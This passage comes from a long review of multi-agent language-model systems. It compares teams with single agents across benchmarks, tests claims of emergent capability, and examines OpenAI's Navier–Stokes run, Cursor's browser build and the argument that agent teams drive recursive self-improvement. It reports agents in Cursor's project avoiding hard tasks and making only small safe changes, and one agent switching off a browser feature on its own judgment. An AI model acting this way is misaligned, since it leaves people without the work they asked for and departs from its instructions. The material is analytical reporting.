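| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
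| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Centralized teams raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent teams lowered it on planning from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%, but results varied too widely for that average to be a guide to any particular task.

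Individual runs suggest why the extremes are so far apart. Agents can easily divide up a question about a company, with one reading the news, another reading the official filings, and a third looking at operations. A single agent does these in turn and covers each one thinly. In the planning task, a single agent can craft a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials, and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and spent its budget on messages about the job, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

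Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, and gave the single agent more rounds to make up for working alone. But centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total, because they succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% against 46.6%) with less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the teams' losses on planning are well supported, but their gain on financial analysis is less certain, because a single agent might also have improved with three times the tokens.

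### Falling returns and error amplification

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. According to this formula, extra agents help less the better the single agent already is, and they start to lower the success rate once the single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Some effect of this kind is to be expected, because a team can improve only on tasks a single agent would fail, and the overhead of coordination doesn't shrink as those tasks become rarer.

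The 45% figure deserves little trust. It comes from the ratio of two coefficients, 0.040 and 0.236, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The term for falling returns was significant in the ordinary analysis ($p = 0.004$) but not in one that accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark ($p = 0.105$). Kim and colleagues call falling returns their most robust finding, but the term that passed the stricter test was the single agent's success rate on its own, which mainly shows that every system does better on easier tasks. The rule fit 15 of 16 pairings of a model with the software or command-line benchmark. Contrary to the rule, however, decentralized teams gained on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralized teams lost on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded 34.4% of the time.

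The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones, with decentralized and hybrid teams in between. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's record. Measured by failed tasks, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3, and it could not have been near 17 because single agents already failed on about half. Error amplification also did not predict success once the formula included the other measures of coordination. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that teams without cross-checking keep their members' mistakes. Architectures with some cross-checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

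The formula accounts for only about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A version with just the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. The full formula correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the omitted configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. But when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research, the formula wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid architecture would do best. The best team improved on the single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2, 38.9% with Gemini 3 Pro and 41.2% with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 was the strongest of the three when working alone, so the results fit the pattern of teams helping less when the single agent is stronger.

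### Questions that fit into one context

The case for a single agent is stronger when all the agents read the same material. To test their argument about information lost in messages, Tran and Kiela used questions that chain several facts, such as which castle stands in the city where a certain album's band formed. Four models answered alone and in five kinds of team, without tools and under the same caps on thinking tokens. The table shows average accuracy for the single agent, for debate, and for a chain of workers that solve the question step by step.

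| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Chain of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

At 100 tokens, the budget is too small for useful reasoning by either a single agent or a team. From 500 tokens on, the single agent has the best average, but its lead over debate shrinks from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, where debate leads by three to five points at every budget. Prompting the single agent to first weigh several readings of the question closes part of that gap at most budgets.

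The budgets were upper limits, and single agents often stopped far below them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent's visible reasoning averaged less than 300 tokens. The chain of workers averaged about 500 and still did worse. When Tran and Kiela compared individual answers, they found that the chain considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often the chain drifted away from the question.

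They also damaged the text to see when a team would catch up. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain of workers was clearly better when they replaced 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept a small lead. In this test, the team did better only when the text was badly corrupted, not when it was just long or cluttered.

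Li and colleagues did not compare teams at equal cost, so their results don't show that collaboration caused the initial rise in accuracy in their group chats. The later fall is more informative because the larger teams did worse despite spending more, but it rests on few questions. In a second chat design, accuracy on abstract algebra was 75% with four or five agents and 50% with six. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell as agents joined, with no initial rise.

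### Small agents against one large model

A developer may mainly want the same result for less money, whichever model produces it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a multi-agent system built on a model with 8 billion parameters with a single agent on a model four times as large. Both could search the web, run code and inspect files. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator delegated these jobs to three specialists and kept a short structured record of the results.

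When reasoning was switched on for the small system's orchestrator and for the large agent, the two systems each scored 23.0% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The small system scored higher on competition mathematics, 55.0% to 45.0%, and slightly lower on the other three benchmarks. It took an average of 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 34.3 for the large agent.

Teamwork probably doesn't explain this. On the mathematics problems, the reasoning orchestrator never called its specialists. Removing the coding specialist raised the score to 60.0%, while removing the structured record lowered it to 36.7%. The important factor was how the harness rebuilt the orchestrator's context at each step. Each specialist also answered in a single model call, so it was a tool rather than an agent under the definition used here. The study is good evidence that a well-managed context can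 make up for a smaller model, but much weaker evidence about groups. Żywot and colleagues tested only one family of models.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of these results are compatible, because the tasks differ in what a second agent can contribute. In financial analysis, the agents read different documents. On Tran and Kiela's questions, the agents all started from the same text, so their messages could not add new evidence. In the planning task, each step depended on the one before.

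*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple model of the trade-off between shorter contexts and lossy handovers, in which a step's chance of failure depends on how much text is in the agent's context and how many tokens it can use for thinking. The paper also compares a longer run with several parallel ones. Suppose an LLM fails 30% of the time, 40% of those failures are shared by all its attempts, and longer thinking never brings its failure rate below 20%. Enough parallel attempts can then bring the failure rate down towards 12%, so they are the better use of a large budget. If the attempts shared 80% of their failures, the limit would be 24%, and longer thinking would be the better use.

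Whether a team helps also depends on the model's ability. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5-mini did better on command-line tasks each time the team grew, while the weaker GPT-5-nano did about the same at every size. Together with the results from Li and colleagues' small models, this suggests that agents need a certain level of ability before they can use one another's work. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the first step from one agent to a team improved results by 15.2% under one scoring method and 3.0% under another.

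### Bug search, game building and scattered facts

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three experiments with newer Claude models. They show that a team's performance depends heavily on whether its agents need each other's work. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned sections of the code.

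With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or 3.2 per million. The group's rate was about three times as high, but about half of its flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, the group found roughly 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable by that measure.

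Much of the advantage may therefore come from the freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. A fair test would give independent agents the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens. The large group also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so a developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to run both methods.

Programmers on a shared project depend on each other's work more than bug hunters do. In the second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They submitted their changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the common version. The 80-agent groups opened 876 pull requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted with one another. The share that was merged fell steeply as these groups grew.

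Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but largely by avoiding collaboration. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial code sharing. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor. The experiment had no single-agent game for comparison, so it can't show whether a group was worth its cost. It does show that coordination overhead depends on the model, and that agents can have a high merge rate while doing little joint work.

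The third experiment isolated the effect of communication. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts needed to identify the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups on the other models in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

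The group had all the necessary information, and one agent could use it, so the loss arose in the discussion. The agents either did not mention their private facts or dropped them once a consensus had formed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found similarly that agents using an open model did worse than random guessing among four options when they debated split evidence. When all the facts fit into one context, giving them to one agent is both cheaper and more reliable. When they do not fit, the Mythos 5 result suggests that the loss from discussion is shrinking in the strongest models.

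### Newer models and longer tasks

The strongest evidence for teams comes from long tasks in which a program can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on twelve such tasks, including speeding up GPU code, writing a machine-checkable proof and exploiting flaws in a browser. It compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum and had no manager. Each agent worked for twelve hours, and only the best result counted.

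The teams won on ten of the twelve tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the proof, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. The comparison at ten agents is the clearest because it involves only one team, which scored higher on average than the best of ten lone agents on eight tasks. Both sides used the same model and the same number of agent-hours, but they may have used different numbers of tokens.

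Wang and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the expected best of $N$ attempts, where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $a_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma a_N$$

In a machine learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. Since $a_{100}$ is about 2.5 and $a_{10}$ about 1.5, the formula predicts about 82 points for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. The teams' higher average outweighs their smaller number of attempts. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, and it predicted the winner correctly on nine of the twelve tasks.

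This changes the lesson of Tran and Kiela's experiments, which covered short questions. On longer work, a single agent given a team's budget may be unable to use it well. On the machine learning task, doubling a lone agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average only from 52.0 to 52.7 points. Two agents sharing a forum for six hours gained 5.4 points at the same cost.

Performance still declines in large teams, though the decline starts at a larger team size than in Li and colleagues' chats. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a single large team, its score fell when it grew from 64 to 100 agents, and ten teams of ten did 8% to 30% better than one team of 100. Central control looks less useful than it did in Kim and colleagues' financial analysis, since teams with a manager that assigned the work did worse than teams without one. The automatic scorer may explain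 this, because it catches bad attempts that the manager would otherwise have to catch.

Falling returns also appear in other work, but the 45% threshold does not. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that a single agent already did well and much more on hard ones. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports a gain from a much higher starting point on the web research benchmark that Kim and colleagues used. At about 3.5 million tokens per question, four separate agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.0% of questions correctly, eight debating agents 73.0%, and eight agents that could read one another's messages in a shared store 79.8%. A single agent using the store for its own notes also achieved part of this improvement, so communication between agents accounts for only some of it.

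Teams of a cheap model can also compete with a better model at the same price. Wang and colleagues compared their Qwen teams with five runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, and the teams won on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6-sol scored high, but its results were similar from run to run, so additional runs added little.

The largest groups tested so far had the same time limit as the single agent, but not the same token budget. In *Agensh* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol had six hours to reproduce complex software. The share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of the five programs, 128 agents passed 50.9% of the tests and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%, a gain of about four points for eight times as many agents. That gain may be worth the cost when the deadline is fixed, but these results don't show that a thousand agents use their tokens better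 than one.

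## Emergent capability: when a group can do what no member can

In *Agensh*, 1,024 agents passed more software tests in six hours than 128 did, but the smaller group might have caught up if given more time. People often call such results "emergent", but the word can mean a gain in speed, a new ability, or behaviour that nobody planned, and each needs different evidence.

### Three meanings of emergence

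The most common gain is more output in less time, as when the bus team works in parallel. A single agent could finish the same report, but it would take longer.

An *emergent capability* is an ability that a group has but no member has alone, even with the same tools and the group's whole token budget. Suppose three agents find a timetable that lets forty electric buses charge at a depot with a weak power connection. This is an emergent capability only if a single agent would fail however it used the three agents' combined tokens. Without the budget condition, almost any large group would qualify just by using more tokens than one agent.

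Undesigned behaviour is a pattern that no developer put into the code or the prompts. It isn't always useful: the agents writing a report might all avoid the hardest chapter, which would make the report worse.

Researchers also use the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are absent in small language models and appear in larger ones. A claim about a group instead compares the group with its own members, while the model stays the same. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that emergent abilities in single models can also be a product of the scoring. For example, if a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model with 80% accuracy per digit scores 11%, and one with 95% accuracy scores 60%. The second model seems to have a new skill, although its accuracy per digit is only 15 points higher. All-or-nothing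 scoring can exaggerate the difference between a group and a single agent in the same way.

### Testing a claim of emergent capability

A large group may succeed simply because it makes many attempts. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then 1,000 agents that never exchange a message have about a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. A researcher who tried the same agent ten times would almost certainly see ten failures and might conclude that it lacked the ability. The 63% figure assumes that something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can identify the one success among hundreds of failures. To show that collaboration adds capability, a group therefore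 has to beat the best of an equal number of separate attempts.

The group also has to beat a single agent given the group's whole token budget. Suppose a puzzle has six stages, and an agent has a 30% chance of getting through each. Alone, it finishes with probability $0.3^6$, or 0.07%. With five agents working separately, the chance that at least one finishes is still only about 0.4%. If the five share every solution, they all advance whenever one of them succeeds, and the probability of that at each stage is $1-0.7^5 = 0.83$. They finish about 33% of the time, roughly ninety times as often as five agents working separately.

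But a single agent that could try each stage five times would also finish 33% of the time. In this example, sharing gives the group a new ability only if five attempts by one agent are less likely to include a success than one attempt by each of five agents. That could happen because the single agent's earlier mistakes remain in its context and lead it back to the same ideas.

Another test is to run the same group without messages, or with messages taken from an unrelated run. The unrelated messages keep the amount of text the same but remove the useful content. If the group does just as well, its messages were not the reason for its success.

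A group can depend heavily on its messages and still have little or no advantage over separate agents, so a drop in success when the messages are removed is not enough to show emergent capability. In *s³* (2026), which trains agents to explore as a team, removing the messages lowered the success rate of four agents by 19 percentage points. The communicating team also did better than the best of four agents trained to work alone, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

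### A game that only teams solved

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence of an emergent capability. In the study, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid worlds that come without instructions. Each game has six to ten levels. The agents in a team were identical, had no manager, and posted their findings and failures to a shared log. Each agent had the benchmark's normal allowance of moves.

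In the game FT09, a single agent won 9.4% of the time, the best of three separate agents won 25.9%, and a team of three won 90%. The team was much more reliable, but a single agent could already win sometimes.

In LP85, none of 64 solo runs won, while teams of five won 13 of 20 trials. The true solo success rate could still be as high as about 4.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), but even then, at least one of five separate attempts would win only about 21% of the time. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens on average as five separate agents, so ten attempts are a fairer comparison, and at least one of those would win about 37% of the time. A single agent with five times the normal number of moves had a success rate of at most 10% on any level.

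LP85 therefore passes the tests about as well as any task so far, with some reservations. Park and colleagues gave a single agent the larger budget on only two games, which they chose because communication had helped there. Teams of five won only four of the 25 games. A single agent may also use its budget poorly in one long run. In the shared-store experiment described earlier, an agent that kept notes for itself achieved part of the team's gain. A stricter control would therefore give the single agent fresh contexts and notes on its earlier attempts.

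Whether a game requires a team also depends on the model. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on the benchmark, so a newer model working alone may be able to win a game that Sonnet 4.6 can win only in a team.

A second task, writing a program that packs irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible, shows how agents can build on one another's work. Sixty single agents and twenty teams of three worked for three hours each, a total of 180 agent-hours per condition. The best single agent scored 0.883 and the best team 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message alone and made it fast enough to search more orientations. A third extended the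 rule to count contact with the walls of the box. The best single agent had also tried the contact rule but made less progress with it. The record comes from one run, but the log makes it possible to trace which contributions depended on which.

Both tasks give agents a clear measure of progress. On command-line tasks, where the feedback may not show which partial solution is better, two communicating agents did not outperform two working separately. Teams also need enough resources for each member. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's moves among five agents, the team never got past the first level of LP85 and did worse than the single agent.

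### Riedl's measure of coordination

Success rates show whether a group does better, but not whether its members' actions fit together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game to measure how well they do. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and aren't told the size of the group, only whether the sum is too high or too low. If the sum is too high and every agent lowers its number by 20, the sum falls by 200 and may end up too low. The group does better if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

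The measure divides the information that two agents' actions $X_1$ and $X_2$ provide about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}$$

Information about an outcome is redundant if either agent alone can provide it, unique if only one of them can, and synergistic if it is available only from the two together. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. One coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but both together determine it, so all the information is synergistic. If the outcome is instead the result of the first agent's toss, and the second agent copies that result, all the information is redundant.

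For a whole group, Riedl calculates the score

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, measured from its equal share of the target. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of all its members do. Redundant information counts several times in the sum, so the score can be negative even in a group with some synergy.

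Riedl then compares the scores with those from shuffled records. One shuffle exchanges guesses between agents, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. Both shuffles change the record after the game, so the comparison can detect coordination but can't show what the group would have achieved without it.

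Across 600 groups running on GPT-4.1, the scores were above zero on average, but the effect was small. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 in the main test of this score, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence depends on pooling hundreds of groups. Groups with plain instructions had synergy but were not well coordinated, because the agents tended to overshoot in both directions. Giving the agents personas and asking them to think about what the others might do produced stable, complementary roles but did not significantly raise the success rate. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, which suggests that a group needs both different roles and a common direction.

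Riedl says the experiment was not designed to show that a team beats a single agent. A team probably would not win in this game, because one agent that chose the total itself could find the target by halving the range after each answer. The measure is better suited to detecting undesigned coordination than to establishing a new ability. It is also hard to apply to large groups, because, as Riedl and Rosas note, the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources. Researchers therefore have to examine pairs, small samples or summary scores.

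### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The largest group with a well-documented success solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that this can happen, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. A second AI model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

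OpenAI launched the agents on 1 September 2026 in groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The groups received different problems or different versions of the same problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and proved that singularities occur there too, without any external force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first launch.

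The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, which gives these rough averages:

| Quantity | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Output per agent | 130 billion ÷ 10,000 | 13 million tokens |
| Messages per agent | 2.7 million ÷ 10,000 | 270 |
| Time between an agent's messages | 88 hours ÷ 270 | 20 minutes |
| Output per message | 130 billion ÷ 2.7 million | 48,000 tokens |

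The true averages may differ, because agents joined during the run and other groups also worked on Navier–Stokes. The totals leave out the tokens that agents read. Still, 48,000 tokens is about half the length of a novel, so the agents did a lot of separate work for each message they sent. The number of messages is a poor measure of how useful they were. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, less than a third of actions contributed to success even with the best model, and more communication did not mean better collaboration.

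The run is strong evidence of the group's speed. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent about 100 years. It is much less clear whether the group had an ability its members lacked, because OpenAI reports no comparison with separate agents, one agent on a larger budget, or a group that exchanged no messages.

The agents built on one another's results, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the group's success, but nobody has measured how much the sharing added. Repeated attempts could in principle have been enough. If each agent had a 0.01% chance of finding the proof, at least one of 10,000 agents working separately would find it about 63% of the time. Ruling out such a small chance would take about 30,000 failed solo runs, three times as many as the group had agents.

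Several other things changed along with the size of the group. The agents ran on an internal model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest named model at the time. OpenAI was still training the internal model and switched the agents to a newer version during the run. The proof might therefore have come from a better model rather than a larger group.

People also made some of the most important decisions. They chose the problems, assigned groups to try to prove or disprove smoothness, and concentrated on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result. Later, they had OpenAI's coding agent Codex collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on in follow-up prompts, including to the group that found the proof. Because people directed this sharing, the run is not evidence that the agents would have organised it themselves.

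The agents also started from a promising approach. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to build a singularity from an infinite series of smooth solutions, but the force this required was not smooth. Credit for the proof is also disputed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies using their data to solve the problem but cannot rule out that de-identified data helped improve its models.

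Repeating the Euler run would be a more practical test. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the Navier–Stokes run had cost several million dollars. Researchers could compare a communicating group with 100 agents working separately, giving both the same model version, prompts and sources. They would have to remove the published proofs from the agents' sources and use a model trained before those proofs appeared.

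Emergent capability in groups of thousands of agents remains plausible but unproven, and later successes don't settle the question. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November, but OpenAI's proof was already public by then. The controlled experiments by Park and colleagues used teams of at most five agents, and *Agensh* tested much larger groups without equalising tokens.

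### Cursor's browser

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used a large group of agents to build a web browser called FastRender in January 2026. Lin, a Cursor engineer, explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents initially had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task, but agents often held it too long or failed to release it, so twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. After Cursor replaced the locks, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. This caution, which nobody had designed, kept the project from making progress.

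Cursor solved most of these problems by giving agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could appoint more planners for particular areas. Workers each completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. The system ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. In his post, Lin mentioned hundreds of agents working at once, and he later put the peak at about 2,000.

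Willison (2026) built the browser from the published code and found that it displayed his blog and Google's homepage mostly correctly, with obvious glitches. But Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, the browser engineer Oliver Medhurst called the code "incredibly bloated" and pointed out that two other browser projects did much more with far fewer lines.

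An informal comparison soon suggested that building a basic browser did not need a large group. Another programmer, annoyed by the publicity, spent three days directing a single Codex agent, which wrote 20,000 lines of code. Willison found that this browser displayed his blog with everything in place except one image. The comparison is uneven because a skilled person guided the single agent and its browser had a narrower scope. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the company's early attempts with one agent as unsuccessful, but Lin said in an interview that its single agents had made good progress. The group clearly produced more code in less time, but there is little evidence that it could do anything a well-directed single agent could not.

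Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) gives further examples of behaviour that nobody designed. One agent switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the browser's own engine for it was unfinished. Another temporarily added an existing JavaScript engine, QuickJS, so it could continue while other agents worked on the permanent one. Agents also adopted an outside library for page layout, which Lin thought they should perhaps have written themselves. He had never specified in his instructions which parts they had to build from scratch.

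## The argument that teams of agents lead to self-improvement

A group of agents that can write a browser can also write programs that train and test language models. If the models improve as a result, the next group of agents starts from a better model. In *self-improvement*, AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then take over the same work. An agent that corrects a price in its bus report improves the report but not itself, because the next agent will be no better.

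*Recursive self-improvement* usually refers to full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says this has not happened yet. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an *intelligence explosion* as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

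The argument that teams of agents lead to self-improvement has four premises:

1. Groups of agents can outperform their members.
2. AI research is work that such groups can do.
3. Developers, or the agents themselves, can use the results to build better agents.
4. Each round of improvement makes the next round at least as productive.

If all four are true, AI progress can sustain itself. If only the first three are true, AI systems still improve AI systems, but each round adds less than the one before, and progress eventually depends on other inputs again, such as more chips or new human ideas.

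### What the group has to contribute

Groups of agents outperform their members on some tasks, mainly long ones in which a program can score every attempt. It is much less clear that large groups have abilities their members lack, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run included no comparison that could show this. The argument for self-improvement doesn't require such emergent abilities, because a group that only does the same research faster is enough, as long as the research leads to better agents.

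Speed matters because an AI company can run a very large number of agents. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers' worth of work OpenAI's computers could support if its models reached expert level at today's running costs:

$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}}{5\times 10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2\times 10^{7}\ \text{researchers}$$

OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models in one test wrote about half a million tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. If half a million tokens is a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million because the number of tokens needed for a day's work is so uncertain.

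This calculation measures how much text the agents could write, not how many different ideas they would have. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, ten teams of ten agents did better than one team of 100. Twenty million copies would contribute much less than twenty million independent researchers, and the size of this difference matters for the fourth premise.

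### Whether agents can do AI research

AI research includes programming, running experiments, interpreting results and choosing what to work on. Agents are much better at the parts that a program can check.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the latest measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

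The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

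METR also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so this failure is directly relevant to the premise.

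The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the models by the standards they apply to human work. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

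None of the six models in the November round met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a group of agents that has to select its own best results may choose badly.

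The 82% is compatible with nothing having passed, because a piece of work can satisfy most of the criteria and still need a person to fix it. The complete standard matters for an automated research group because if every project needs a person to repair it, the number of people limits the number of projects.

In the best example of a team of agents doing research, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80, the researchers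 would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79.

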